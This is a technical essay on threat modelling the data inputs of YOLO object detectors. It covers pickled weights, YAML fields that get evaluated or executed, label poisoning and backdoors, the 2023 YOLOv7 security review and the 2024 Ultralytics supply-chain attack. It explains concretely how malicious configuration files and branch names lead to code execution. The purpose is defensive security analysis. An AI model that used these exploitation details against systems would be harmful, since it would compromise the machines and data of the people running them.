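# Threat modelling the data inputs of an object detector: configuration files, weights, archives, images, video streams and URLs

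## What an object detector reads and how an input can attack it

An object detector is a program that finds and labels objects in images. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "helmet" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software uses that list to count cars, slow a vehicle, or raise an alarm when someone on a building site isn't wearing a helmet. The core of a detector is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's boxes closely match the boxes that people drew on example images.

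YOLO is a popular family of detectors. The name stands for "You Only Look Once", because one network processes the whole image in a single pass. This makes the models fast enough for live video and, according to *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), attractive for uses such as autonomous driving.

Before an object detector outputs its first detection, it has usually read one or two configuration files, unpacked an archive, loaded a weights file and opened some network connections. The data in any of these steps may come from someone the operator doesn't know. A system's attack surface is the set of all points where data that an attacker may control enters it. At nearly every such point, a parser converts the bytes of a file or stream into structures a program can use.

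### From dataset to deployed model

Suppose a construction firm wants a camera system that detects missing helmets. Ultralytics (2026), the company that develops the current YOLO26 models, offers a ready-made dataset called Construction-PPE (personal protective equipment). It has 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, with 14,863 boxes in 12 classes. Class 0 is "helmet", and class 6, "no_helmet", marks a visible head without one. The documented way to train on it takes two Python statements. One loads a file called yolo26n.pt, and the other starts training with the URL of a ZIP archive as the data source. The library downloads and extracts the archive automatically.

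Those two statements start a long series of reads. The .pt file holds initial weights from earlier training on other pictures, so the firm doesn't have to start from random numbers. These files are called checkpoints. PyTorch, the underlying machine-learning library, stores them in pickle, a Python format whose files consist of instructions that can call functions when a program loads them.

The archive contains the images, their labels and a dataset file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings and lists. The file gives the root folder, the two image folders and the twelve class names in order. It also has a "download" field with the address of the archive, for anyone who has the file but not the images.

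A second kind of YAML file describes the network itself, layer by layer. In YOLOv7, an older YOLO model, the user can pass this file to the training script separately. Crighton and colleagues found that if the user leaves it out, the script takes the description from the checkpoint, so a weights file can also serve as a configuration file. They also list a file of training settings and a checkpoint for resuming an interrupted run among the files the script may read.

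Labels are the simplest input. Ultralytics' *Object Detection Datasets Overview* describes one text file per image and one row per object, with five numbers in each row: the class, the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, and its width and height, the last four as fractions of the image. Images come in more formats. One small test set covers twelve supported formats, from JPEG and PNG to HEIC and the raw camera format DNG, and a program that accepts them all needs decoders (parsers that turn compressed data into pixels) for all of them. The Ultralytics guide also documents an alternative dataset format, NDJSON, in which each image's record can include its own URL, so loading a thousand-image dataset could make the program fetch from a thousand addresses that the dataset's author chose.

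Checking every label takes time, so the library saves the result in a label cache, a .cache file that it tries first on later runs. This cache is also an input, though it is easy to overlook because the library writes it. It sits in the dataset's folders, so anyone who can write there, or who shares a dataset that already contains a cache, can supply what the next run reads. A font is a more unusual input. In Ultralytics' code, the function that checks a detection dataset ends by making sure that a font for writing class names onto pictures is present, and downloads one if needed.

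After training, the firm exports the model, converting it to a format that suits the machine where it will run. Common formats are ONNX, TensorRT and OpenVINO. The deployed program loads the exported file and then reads its input. The sources Ultralytics lists for YOLO26 include image and video files, web addresses, YouTube videos, webcams, the contents of the screen, and camera streams over the network protocols RTSP, RTMP and TCP. They also include a text file with one stream address per line, so one small file can connect the detector to eight cameras at once.

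### What an attacker can achieve

Code execution means an attacker's instructions run with the permissions of the program that read the input. On a training machine, those permissions often include access to the whole dataset, the finished weights, and passwords or keys for cloud storage.

Denial of service covers anything that makes the system crash, stall, or run out of memory or disk. By default, YOLO26's prediction function keeps the results for every frame of a video in memory until the end, and Ultralytics warns that long inputs can exhaust the memory. A "stream" setting avoids this by returning one result at a time. If a service keeps the default and accepts videos from the public, a very long but valid video may be enough to stop it.

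The remaining effect is the hardest to notice, because the program runs normally but the model, or its predictions, are wrong. Suppose a label row begins with 6, the class for a bare head. Changing the 6 to a 0 would train the network to classify that bare head as a helmet. Ultralytics' label check would accept the altered row, which meets all its requirements: five columns, coordinates between 0 and 1 (with a tolerance of one per cent), and a whole-number class below the number of classes. Altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants is called data poisoning. If the bad behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is in view, such as a particular sticker on a jacket, the model has a backdoor.

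An attacker can also change predictions without modifying the weights. Some exported models contain no class names, and the prediction function can read the names for those models from a dataset YAML file. If the attacker swaps "helmet" and "no_helmet" in that file, an alarm for missing helmets goes off for workers who are wearing them.

One effect can lead to another. Crighton and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over another program on the training machine, then corrupts the weights by writing to the saved training state. It is still useful to distinguish the effects because they need different defences. For example, a memory limit won't catch a false label. Careful label review might, but it won't stop a malicious checkpoint.

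### Code by design and bugs in parsers

Input data can lead to code execution by two quite different routes.

Some formats allow code by design. Pickle is the main example, and another is the "download" field of a dataset YAML, which may hold a Python script instead of a web address. A malicious file in such a format is valid, and the loader handles it as its developers intended, so there is no bug for an update to fix. Users can reduce the risk by changing the format, restricting what the loader will do, or accepting such files only from people whose code they would run anyway.

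The label cache is an example of data whose loader has been restricted. An older copy of the library's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs, reads the cache as an ordinary pickle with no limit on what it may call. It checks the version number only after loading, when any hidden instructions would already have run. The current Ultralytics code still loads the cache before checking it, but the loader now has an allowlist that permits it to rebuild only numerical arrays and file paths. This closes the easy route to code execution but doesn't prove that the cached labels are correct. The later check compares a fingerprint of the dataset's file names, sizes and modification times with one stored in the cache itself, so it detects stale caches well but forged ones poorly.

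The other route is a bug in a parser that should only handle data. An image file gives its width and height near the beginning, and a decoder reserves memory for that many pixels. If the rest of the file holds more pixels and the decoder does not check, it writes past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever the program keeps there. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to redirect the program. The file is malformed, but the fault is in the decoder, so updating the decoder does fix the problem. Until somebody finds the bug, the best protection is to run the decoder where it can do little damage. Validation is only a partial answer, because a program usually has to parse a file to validate it. The image check in Ultralytics' library, for instance, opens each picture with the imaging library Pillow before it can reject anything.

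Some flaws fall between parser bugs and formats that carry code by design. Crighton and colleagues found that YOLOv7 passes strings from the model YAML to a Python function that evaluates them as code. The YAML parser works correctly, and the format was not meant to carry programs. An attacker needs only a valid file, as with a format that carries code by design, but the developers can remove this flaw because it is an ordinary mistake.

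### Starting from the data

With this many inputs, a team needs an orderly way to decide which to examine. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, describes threat modelling as a family of structured, repeatable processes for making rational security decisions. These processes produce a threat model, which is a structured account of what a system protects, what data it accepts, who might attack it and how.

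Most threat models divide the system into trust zones, whose components trust one another, and data that crosses a zone's boundary needs checking. The helmet project has at least three zones: the public internet, the network where the firm trains the model, and the network where the model runs. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that reviewed YOLOv7, draws a boundary wherever a security control guards, or should guard, a connection between components, so a dataset download crosses a boundary even if nothing checks it.

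Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, take selected data as the unit of analysis. They present their method as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence for particular data within a system, so that an organization does not have to rely only on general "best practice" advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the guide in March 2016 as Special Publication 800-154. It is still a draft, though NIST said in January 2025 that it plans to finalize it. Trail of Bits takes its idea of an attack vector from this draft. A vector combines a source component with the data that an attacker uses to reach a weakness in the destination. By that definition, the Construction-PPE archive from its publisher's release page and the same archive from a shared office drive belong to two different vectors, because different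 people can tamper with each.

Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* is much quicker. It typically takes half an hour, and Mozilla counts anything over an hour as a failure. Participants first fill in a data dictionary, which lists everything the service stores, processes or can see. They then grade the damage to reputation, productivity and finances, from low to maximum, if that data became public, wrong or unavailable. A problem is graded low if it would occupy a small team for less than a day and maximum if it would take them more than a week. Mozilla tells participants not to spend much time on likelihood or existing safeguards, and the method saves time by not recording types of attacker. Mozilla states that this is not a full threat model and recommends doing one when the impact is high or maximum.

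A detector's data dictionary therefore needs two more columns, one for where each input comes from and one for who can change it. The helmet project's dictionary might look like this.

| Input | Where it comes from | Who can change it | Serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset YAML | Publisher or colleague | Its author; anyone with write access to the folder | Code execution; swapped class names |
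| Model YAML | Code repository, or inside a checkpoint | Contributors; the checkpoint's author | Code execution where the program evaluates strings |
| Initial weights | Release page or model-sharing site | The uploader; whoever takes over the account | Code execution; a backdoor |
| Archive | Web address | The publisher; whoever controls the server | Full disk; files written outside the intended folder |
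| Images and labels | Many photographers and annotators | Any of them | Poisoned model; code execution through a decoder bug |
| Label cache | The library's own earlier run | Anyone with write access to the dataset | False labels; code execution with old loaders |
| Exported model | The firm's own training machine | Anyone who can reach the storage in between | Wrong predictions |
| Live source | Camera or member of the public | Anyone in view of the camera or on its network | Crash; wrong predictions; code execution through a decoder bug |

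### One file on two machines

A file's name and format do not determine how dangerous it is. For example, a dataset YAML can hold a short Python script in its "download" field. The script may have a legitimate purpose, such as handling a dataset that comes in several parts and needs its labels converted. When training begins, Ultralytics' code looks for the validation images in their expected location. If they are all there, it ignores the field. If any are missing, it downloads the archive if the field is an archive's web address, and runs the field as Python if it is anything else.

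The script in this file runs only when the images are missing from the disk. An engineer who keeps the images on her laptop can therefore open the file every day for months without running the script. If she then copies the file to a rented server with an empty disk, the server runs the script immediately, with whatever keys and network access the training job has. The script she wrote would only download her images, but if somebody has since edited the file in a shared folder, the server could run any code that person added. Her earlier runs on the laptop would not have revealed the change, because they never executed the script.

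If the same YAML had come inside a ZIP archive that she passed directly to the training call, as in the Construction-PPE instructions, the library would have turned off automatic downloading and stopped with an error about missing images. If the server had instead been a disposable container with no keys and no route to the firm's network, the script would still have run, but there would have been very little to steal.

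## The 2023 threat model of YOLOv7

Crighton and colleagues did this kind of analysis on YOLOv7 in 2023. Two consultants at Trail of Bits built a threat model between May 30 and June 2. Two others then reviewed the code from June 7 to June 16, using the threat model to decide where to look. Each stage took two engineer-weeks, and the report came out on October 31.

The threat model was what Trail of Bits calls lightweight, meaning that the team only writes down threat scenarios, each describing how an attacker could exploit a single connection across a trust boundary. For a comprehensive threat model, the team would also combine scenarios, research them further and rate the results. For YOLOv7, the code review did part of this additional work by looking for flaws that would make the scenarios possible.

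### Inputs, zones and attackers

The inventory has eleven kinds of input. Six are file types used mainly in training: YAML, .pt weights, plain text, Bash scripts (commands for a Unix shell), JSON and ZIP. Images can have any of nine extensions (bmp, jpg, jpeg, png, tif, tiff, dng, webp and mpo), and videos any of eight (mov, avi, mp4, mpg, mpeg, m4v, wmv and mkv). The network inputs are HTTP, HTTPS with its certificate files, and the camera protocols RTSP and RTMP, which count as one input. YOLOv7's outputs are models in the TorchScript, TorchScript-Lite, CoreML and ONNX formats.

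The reviewers sorted the components into four zones. The internet contains the outside data sources, both fixed collections such as Microsoft's COCO dataset and data gathered as needed from many websites or live cameras. The training network contains the training machine, the stored data and any other programs running there. The YOLO training system is inside the training network and contains the scripts and the files they load. The deployment network contains the trained model and the server that runs it.

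Eight connections link these zones or run inside them. Four begin on the internet. One carries other people's images into a public dataset, and the other three bring datasets, configuration files and software dependencies to the training side. Three more are local. The scripts read configuration files from disk, PyTorch reads environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the session that started it), and monitoring tools such as TensorBoard read the training results. The last carries the finished model to the machine that will use it. The reviewers entered "None" under "authentication" for both the scraped images and the software dependencies, even though the dependencies run code on the training machine.

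They also listed six kinds of actor. An actor may be malicious, be tricked into helping an attack, or simply suffer from one.

- **End user:** someone who can submit live data to a deployed model.
- **Dependency upstream:** the source of the software packages YOLOv7 needs.
- **Data upstream:** the source of the images or videos.
- **Network insider:** an attacker with access to at least one machine on the model's network, though not necessarily the model's own.
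- **Local attacker:** an attacker with access to the model's machine.
- **Malicious contributor:** an attacker with full or partial control over YOLO's source code.

### Thirteen scenarios

The report's table has thirteen scenarios, although the accompanying Trail of Bits blog post, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, gives a total of twelve. The reviewers grouped the scenarios by what the attacker compromises.

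Six of the scenarios concern the dataset. An attacker could take over the server that hosts it, or intercept the download, and supply an altered copy. The threat model lists interception of unencrypted HTTP separately. A network insider could change the copy in local storage, and someone upstream could poison the data so that false labels reach every user. Malicious code in an image-processing dependency could alter the images before training. The last scenario involves img2dataset, a tool that builds datasets by fetching images from many websites. If one of those domains expires, an attacker can register it and choose the images served from it, poisoning a small part of the dataset without breaking into any system.

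Three scenarios concern the host machine. An attacker could gain control of a program with few privileges, either from elsewhere on the network or by compromising the program's supplier. An attacker who already has some access could set environment variables that PyTorch loads at startup. An attacker could also insert malicious code into YOLO or a dependency and take over the machine that runs it.

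The other four threats concern the YOLO process itself. A local attacker could put code in a configuration file or corrupt the weights through a compromised monitoring tool. Malicious code in YOLO or a dependency could covertly change the model's predictions without attacking the machine. A malformed image or video could exploit a flaw in YOLO's scripts or a dependency.

None of the thirteen names the end user as an actor. The malformed image comes from "data upstream", though anyone with access to a public upload form could send one. The code reviewers partly filled this gap with the examples in their findings. In one, an attacker sends malformed images to a running detector, and in another the attacker is a paying customer of a cloud service.

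### Twelve findings

The code review produced twelve findings. The blog post lists three of medium severity, but the report and the company's catalogue entry, Trail of Bits' *YOLOv7* (2023), each list two.

| No. | Finding | Input concerned | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell commands built from text | Folder and git branch names | High | High |
| 2 | Models stored as pickle | Weights | High | High |
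| 3 | Configuration text evaluated as code | Model YAML | High | High |
| 4 | The same evaluation, reached through a pretrained model | Weights | High | High |
| 5 | Operating-system commands built from text | Dataset YAML; command-line options | High | High |
| 6 | Documentation links to unencrypted HTTP | Dataset downloads | Low | High |
| 7 | Weak check for YouTube addresses | Video URLs | Low | High |
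| 8 | Downloads and unzips from any address | Dataset YAML; ZIP archives | Low | High |
| 9 | Little validation in the code for an inference server | Images and videos | Medium | High |
| 10 | Exported model can behave differently from the original | Exported model | Medium | High |
| 11 | No tests of the code | All | Informational | High |
| 12 | Crash on an invalid image size | Image-size option | Low | Low |

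Finding 1 comes from the way YOLOv7 uses git, a version-control program, to tell users which version of the code they have and whether it is out of date. One function inserts a folder's path into a command and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Another does the same with the name of the current git branch, a separate line of development within a project. The shell treats certain characters as the start of a new command, so if a folder or branch name contains them, the shell may run part of the name as a command. Crighton and colleagues found seven calls of this kind in three files. To exploit one, an attacker would have to get the victim to use a folder or branch with a malicious name.

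They recommend passing git each part of the command as a separate item, without a shell. This is good advice because no shell would then interpret the name. Their own reason, that Python would refuse items containing spaces, is mistaken, since Python accepts them. The eleven kinds of input don't include folder names or branch names, so a reviewer working only from that list would have had little reason to examine them.

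Finding 12 is a small bug in how the detection script handles image sizes. The network shrinks each image by a fixed factor called the stride, so the image size must be a multiple of it. With a stride of 32, for example, 640 pixels is valid and 650 is not. The script corrects an invalid size. By default it also traces the model, which means running it on an example input and recording the operations. The tracing step receives the user's original size instead of the corrected one, and the program stops with an error. An attacker who can set the image size can therefore stop the detector, and an honest user can do the same by accident. The developers can fix the bug by passing the corrected size to the tracing step.

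Finding 11 is that the code had no automated tests. The developers measured how well the trained model found objects, but they did not test whether individual functions handled valid and invalid input correctly. The reviewers believed that such tests would have prevented several other findings, including the division-by-zero errors in finding 9. They recommended adding these tests, along with the code scanners Semgrep and CodeQL. In their example of the possible harm, an attacker watches the public repository until a developer accidentally reintroduces an old, critical flaw, then uses it against a system that relies on YOLOv7.

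### Severe but hard to exploit

Trail of Bits rates severity by the damage a flaw could do and difficulty by what an attacker needs to exploit it. High severity means the flaw could affect many users, with serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. Low difficulty means the flaw is well known and attackers have a tool for it or could easily script one. Medium difficulty means an attacker must write an exploit or know the system in depth. High difficulty usually means an attacker needs privileged access or must discover another weakness.

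Eleven of the twelve findings are rated high difficulty. The reviewers explain this rating most clearly for pickled weights, where the attacker must first get a malicious file to the victim. The same reasoning applies to the findings on configuration files, archives and command-line options. Most of these flaws are simple to trigger once an attacker controls the input, so the rating mainly measures how hard it is to gain that control.

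How difficult an attack is depends on the deployment, and the reviewers did not model a particular one. A service that lets customers upload their own weights already gives them the control that the reviewers assumed would be hard to get. Even if customers can't upload weights, the rating of finding 9 is hard to defend, because end users, as the reviewers define them, can submit live data to a deployed model. Trail of Bits also points out that developers commonly download datasets, weights and configuration files from public sites such as PyTorch Hub, where an attacker could upload a malicious file. A team should check who can supply each file in its own system before treating a high-difficulty finding as low priority. Trail of Bits strongly recommends that anyone already running YOLOv7 refuse datasets, models, configuration files and all other external inputs from end users until the code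 is improved.

### Disclosure without a reply

Trail of Bits wrote to YOLOv7's maintainers on May 24, 2023, inviting them to take part in the review, and again on June 9, after the review had begun. On July 10 it told them about several security findings, and on July 26 it sent a formal notice with a planned release date of August 21. The maintainers never replied. Trail of Bits published the blog post on November 15 and filed the issues in the project's public repository. None of the issues had been fixed, although the reviewers had proposed replacement code for finding 3.

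YOLOv7 came from Academia Sinica, a research institute in Taiwan. Trail of Bits does not blame its developers, writing that academic prototypes are not meant to be ready for production and that the gaps may be acceptable in one. It is concerned that businesses had adopted the code anyway. The reviewers concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for uses that are security-critical or need high availability, such as autonomous vehicles.

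Ecosyste.ms' *WongKinYiu / yolov7*, a record of the repository from about mid-2025, lists 4,351 forks (copies made by other GitHub users). An earlier Ecosyste.ms record dates the last change to August 19, 2024, nine months after the disclosure. The dates don't show whether any change in those months fixed any of the disclosed flaws, so anyone running a fork should check for each one directly.

### Has an attacker who can swap files already won?

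In finding 2, Crighton and colleagues write that an attacker able to serve malicious pickle files can probably carry out other attacks directly, though not always. They thus partly concede the objection that most of these findings hardly matter because an attacker who can replace your files could do worse things anyway.

The objection is strongest against the scenarios with a local attacker. An attacker who already runs commands under the same user account as the training script gains almost nothing by planting code in a configuration file, except perhaps a better hiding place.

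It is much weaker where someone can supply a file but cannot run commands. Someone who publishes weights on a public site has no account on the machines of the people who download them, but can gain access when those people load the file. The same applies to a colleague who can edit a shared dataset folder but cannot use the training job's cloud keys. A malicious pickle file can also steal the keys and then load a working model, so the victim may see nothing wrong.

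So the answer depends on whether the program that reads the file has permissions that the file's supplier lacks. For most downloaded data it does, and the objection fails. The objection also doesn't apply to poisoned images, which are meant to change the model rather than take over a machine.

### The Ultralytics attack of December 2024

On December 4, 2024, a malicious version of Ultralytics' detector package appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Ultralytics' code is separate from YOLOv7 but reads much the same inputs. Woodruff, one of the nine people who prepared the YOLOv7 report, reconstructed the attack in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (2025).

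Ultralytics uses GitHub Actions, which runs scripts automatically when something happens in a software project. One script tidied the formatting of pull requests, the changes that outsiders propose. It inserted the name of the outsider's git branch into a shell command and had access to the project's secrets. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker opened two draft pull requests whose branch names contained commands. The shell ran the commands, which stole several access tokens.

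One token gave access to the build cache, where GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages to speed up later runs. The attacker put altered files there. The release script used this cache to build version 8.3.41, so the finished package contained code that was absent from the public source.

The weakness was the same as in finding 1, a branch name that reaches a shell, but it was in the tooling used to maintain the detector. The history also resembles the attack imagined in finding 11. According to Mend.io's vulnerability database entry *WS-2024-0006* (2026), the flaw had already been reported and Ultralytics had patched it, but a later change reintroduced it.

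The added code downloaded XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. According to OSV's Python security advisory, *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), infection occurred when a script created a YOLO model, which is the first thing most training scripts do. Version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for a little over twelve hours. The next release, 8.3.42, also contained the miner and stayed up for an hour. TechTarget reported that a user discovered the miner by comparing the package with the source on GitHub, and that some users of Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines, were banned for suspected abuse.

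Ultralytics then fixed the script but did not revoke an old PyPI token that the attacker had stolen. On December 7 the attacker used it to upload version 8.3.45 directly. This version sent out the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, as soon as a program imported it. The free web service that collected them kept only the first hundred requests from Linux machines, and Schulz and colleagues found that these had arrived in 43 seconds. Version 8.3.46 went back to mining. Woodruff considered it very lucky that the attacker had done something so noisy and relatively harmless with a package downloaded tens of millions of times.

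Investigators could tell the two rounds apart because Ultralytics published through a system that issues attestations, which are signed records of the automated process that released a package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that attestations traced the first malicious versions to the real release process, while the later versions had none. A check for missing attestations could therefore have stopped the second round but not the first, because the first round's attestations were genuine.

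### The limits of an input inventory

Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had used a malicious model file. A firm could have reviewed every YAML file, scanned its weights and decoded each image in isolation, and still have run the miner. An input inventory lists what a program reads, so it leaves out the program itself, even though that is also downloaded from the internet and has full permission to run code. The data dictionary for the helmet project therefore needs a row for software packages. The people who can change these packages include the maintainers, anyone who steals their tokens, and anyone who can influence the build.

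Crighton and colleagues did foresee the outcome, as malicious code in YOLO or a dependency appears in both their host and process scenarios. However, they marked third-party dependencies as out of scope, so they considered what a bad dependency could do to YOLOv7 but not how somebody might corrupt one. None of their twelve findings concerns the release process, so an operator could have fixed all twelve and remained just as exposed to this kind of attack.

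Listing the inputs of Ultralytics' formatting script would have helped, because the list would have had to include the branch name, which was untrusted text. Tracing the whole attack would have been harder, because a lightweight threat model examines each connection separately, and the attack went from the branch name to a shell, then to the cache, the package and finally the users.

Khan (2024) described cache poisoning in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* in May 2024, eleven months after the YOLOv7 threat model. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) warns that threat modelling can document only the risks present at the time, and recommends revising the model when a component, zone, actor or connection changes and when new risks come to light. Attackers were still using cache poisoning in May 2026, when one combined a pull request with a poisoned build cache against TanStack, a set of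 web-development libraries, according to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*. In October 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, according to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

The Ultralytics case also complicates the YOLOv7 report's advice to keep dependencies as up to date as possible and check them with pip-audit, a tool that looks up installed packages in published advisories. An operator who updated every day could have installed the miner, and the Python advisory came out only on December 10, three days after the last malicious upload. PyPI recommends that publishers lock their dependencies to exact versions with checksums. An operator who had locked Ultralytics at 8.3.40 would have received none of the four bad releases. Locking also blocks security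 fixes, though, so somebody has to read the advisories and decide when to update.

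## Configuration and dataset files in YAML

A genuine, fully updated copy of a detector can still run an attacker's code if it loads a malicious YAML file. A detector's dataset and model files look harmless in an editor because they contain only words, numbers and lists, but whether any of that text can run depends on the program that reads it.

Object detectors have run code from YAML files in three ways. The older YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 used a YAML loader that could build arbitrary Python objects. YOLOv7 reads a model file as plain text and then evaluates parts of it as Python. In both YOLOv7 and the current Ultralytics library, a dataset file may also contain a script, which the program runs by design. A safer YAML loader fixes only the first of these problems.

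### Loaders that build Python objects

Python programs usually read YAML with the PyYAML library. A YAML value can carry a tag that gives its type, such as a date. PyYAML adds its own tags for Python, and some of these can name a class or function and supply its arguments. A loader that acts on such a tag calls the class or function while reading the file, before the program receives any settings.

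PyYAML's loaders differ in the tags they accept. SafeLoader accepts only the standard ones. It returns text, numbers, dates, lists and dictionaries, and stops with an error at a Python tag. FullLoader was meant to support more Python types while blocking arbitrary function calls, but in versions before 5.4 a crafted file could get past the block. This flaw is catalogued as CVE-2020-14343. Version 5.4, released in January 2021, moved the tags that build arbitrary objects to UnsafeLoader.

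The detector flaws date from the same period. A crafted YAML file leads to code execution in both YOLOv5 (CVE-2021-31680) and YOLOv3 (CVE-2021-31681). Intruder, a security company that republishes vulnerability records, lists the YOLOv5 flaw with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. That score is for a low-complexity attack that needs no account on the victim's machine but does need the victim to open the file. Crighton and colleagues rate YOLOv7's configuration flaw as high difficulty, mainly because it is hard to get the file to the victim. This is consistent with the 7.8 score, which accounts for that difficulty separately, as a need for user interaction.

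The same mistake was still turning up in January 2026, five years after PyYAML 5.4. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-24009 Detail* describes a case in docling-core, a document-processing library. Starting with version 2.21.0, the library read YAML with FullLoader, so an untrusted file could run code if the installed PyYAML was older than 5.4. The developers fixed this in version 2.48.4 by switching to SafeLoader. Users who couldn't upgrade docling-core could upgrade PyYAML instead.

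Either remedy works, but SafeLoader is better for a detector. FullLoader's safety depends on the PyYAML version on each machine, which the detector's developer doesn't control. A detector's settings are all numbers, text and lists, which SafeLoader can load.

### Text that the program evaluates as Python

A row in a YOLOv7 model file looks like this: `[-1, 1, Conv, [64, 3, 2]]`. The `-1` means the layer takes its input from the previous one, and the `1` means there is one copy of the layer. `Conv` is the layer type, a convolution, and the last list holds its arguments, such as the number of output channels.

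The YAML loader reads "Conv" as a string. The function parse_model then uses eval, which evaluates any text as a Python expression, to turn that string into the Python class that builds a convolution. This is convenient because the same call can also handle names from PyTorch and short names such as "nc" for the number of classes. But eval will run any other expression too, including one that starts a program.

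In Crighton and colleagues' example for finding 3, the attacker changes only one layer's list of numbers, replacing it with a list that holds a single string. The string is a Python expression that opens a shell. SafeLoader would accept this file because a list containing a string is ordinary YAML. The code runs when the user starts training with the file. The same text can also arrive inside a checkpoint.

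The reviewers recommend removing eval entirely. The program could construct the layers explicitly, for instance with a table that links each permitted name to its class. Alternatively, the developers could use Pydantic, a library that checks data against a declared structure. The declaration would have to list the permitted names, because a malicious expression would pass a check that only requires a layer's name to be text.

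Ultralytics removed eval from its library in stages. It announced in the release notes for version 8.3.226 (November 2025) that it had replaced all uses of eval with ast.literal_eval, a Python function that accepts only literal values, such as numbers, strings and lists. It turns the text "[640, 640]" into a list of two numbers and rejects any text that calls a function. The change covered configuration values, image sizes, webcam numbers and the metadata of models on Triton, a program for serving models over a network. Aikido's *ultralytics is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025), an advisory from a security company, lists versions 8.0.141 to 8.3.225 as affected and rates the flaw high risk. The flaw mattered little where only the operator chose the settings, but a website that passed its visitors' settings to the library might have let them run code.

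Ultralytics didn't make the same change for metadata stored in exported models, including class names and image size, until version 8.3.234, eight releases later. This metadata comes from whoever made the model, so it was arguably more exposed than some of the places fixed earlier. The release notes also mention a few remaining eval calls, which the developers had marked as safe.

Two such calls to eval were still in the code in November 2026, in a function that guesses what task a model performs. They are harmless as written because the text they evaluate is fixed in the program and no file can change it. A reviewer who searches a detector's code for eval should therefore check where each call's text comes from before reporting a vulnerability.

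Layer names need a different solution because "Conv" is a name, and literal_eval rejects names. Ultralytics now looks up each one among PyTorch's layers, the operations of the image library torchvision, or the names available in its own source file. It stops with an error unless the result is a class derived from PyTorch's Module, the base class of all layers, so it rejects other Python functions even if the lookup finds them. The activation setting selects a mathematical function applied after each layer. The library parses this setting's text without running it and accepts only a PyTorch layer class with literal arguments.

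These checks prevent the code execution described in finding 3, but a model file can still stop the program. The parser sets no upper limit on the number of copies in a row, so a file that sets this number to a billion instead of 1 could exhaust the machine's memory.

### The "download" field

Crighton and colleagues describe YOLOv7's version of the "download" field under finding 5, which concerns os.system, a Python function that passes text to the shell. They list 17 os.system calls in seven files and consider many of them open to attack. One call, in the training script, runs a shell command that includes a cloud storage folder name taken from the command line.

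The call for datasets runs in both training and testing. If the validation images are missing and the field starts with "http" and ends with ".zip", YOLOv7 downloads the archive and unpacks it with a shell command that includes the file name from the URL. If the images are missing and the field holds anything else, YOLOv7 passes the whole text to the shell.

As a short-term fix for finding 5, the reviewers recommend limiting or sanitizing user input. That could work for a storage folder name, which needs only letters, digits and a few other characters, but it can't work for a field that may hold any command, because a malicious command is as valid there as a harmless one.

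The current Ultralytics library runs the field with exec, which executes text as a Python program, instead of passing it to the shell. This prevents accidents with shell characters but gives an attacker just as much power, since Python can start a shell. The function that does it is Ultralytics' check_det_dataset, which as of November 2026 works in this order:

1. It finds the dataset file. If the user has supplied a ZIP or TAR archive, it unpacks the archive, looks for a YAML file inside and switches automatic download off.
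2. It loads the YAML and checks it. Certain keys must have the right type, the file must name training and validation images, and the number of class names must match the stated number of classes.
3. It works out the full path of each image folder.
4. It looks for the validation images, or for another set such as the test images if the calling program has requested that.
5. If a path is missing, it uses the "download" field, provided that the field isn't empty and automatic download is on. Otherwise it stops with an error.

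In the last step, the field counts as an archive address if it is a web address with one of eight endings, such as ".zip" or ".tar". The possible outcomes are these:

| What the user supplies | Validation path | "download" field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAML file | Exists | Anything | The library ignores the field |
| YAML file | Missing | Archive address | The library downloads and unpacks the archive |
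| YAML file | Missing | Any other text | The text runs as Python |
| YAML file | Missing | Empty | Error |
| Archive containing the YAML | Missing | Anything | Error |

The condition about missing images protects an engineer who already has the images if an attacker changes only the script. But the path of the validation images comes from the same YAML file, so an attacker who can edit the script can usually edit the path too. If the new path leads to a folder that doesn't exist, the script runs on every machine, even those that already have the images. It can then create the folder and copy real images into it, so that training continues normally.

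The rule for archives is stronger, because the dataset's author can't change it from inside the YAML. But it applies only when the user passes the archive itself. Once the library unpacks the archive, the YAML is an ordinary file on disk. If an engineer later passes that file or its folder to the training call, perhaps to avoid unpacking the archive again, automatic download is on by default and a script in the file can run.

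This design is deliberate. A comment beside the exec call tells a code-checking tool to ignore it, so the developers evidently knew that the tool would flag it. They presumably chose this design for convenience. A script lets a newcomer start training with a single command, even on a dataset that needs special preparation. It also records how to prepare the data, so that two teams who use the same file get the same images. For the dataset files that come with the library, the scripts add almost no risk, because anyone who installs the package already runs code from the same developers.

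The argument fails for YAML files from anyone else, because the function treats them the same way as files from the package. Few people would expect a list of folders and class names to contain code. A reader who opens the file may see forty lines of Python that look like any other download script.

Ultralytics' function for classification datasets, which sort whole images into classes, shows that automatic download doesn't need an executable field. If the user gives only the name of a dataset that isn't on the disk, the function downloads an archive of that name from Ultralytics' own address or, for ImageNet, runs a script from the package. It does neither when the user supplies a path. Detection datasets could work the same way: the package would contain the scripts for well-known datasets, and other people's files would contain only archive addresses. A dataset that needed special preparation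 would then need a separate Python file. Many users would run that file without reading it, but they would know they were running a program and could run it on a machine without keys.

### Configuration that names code stored elsewhere

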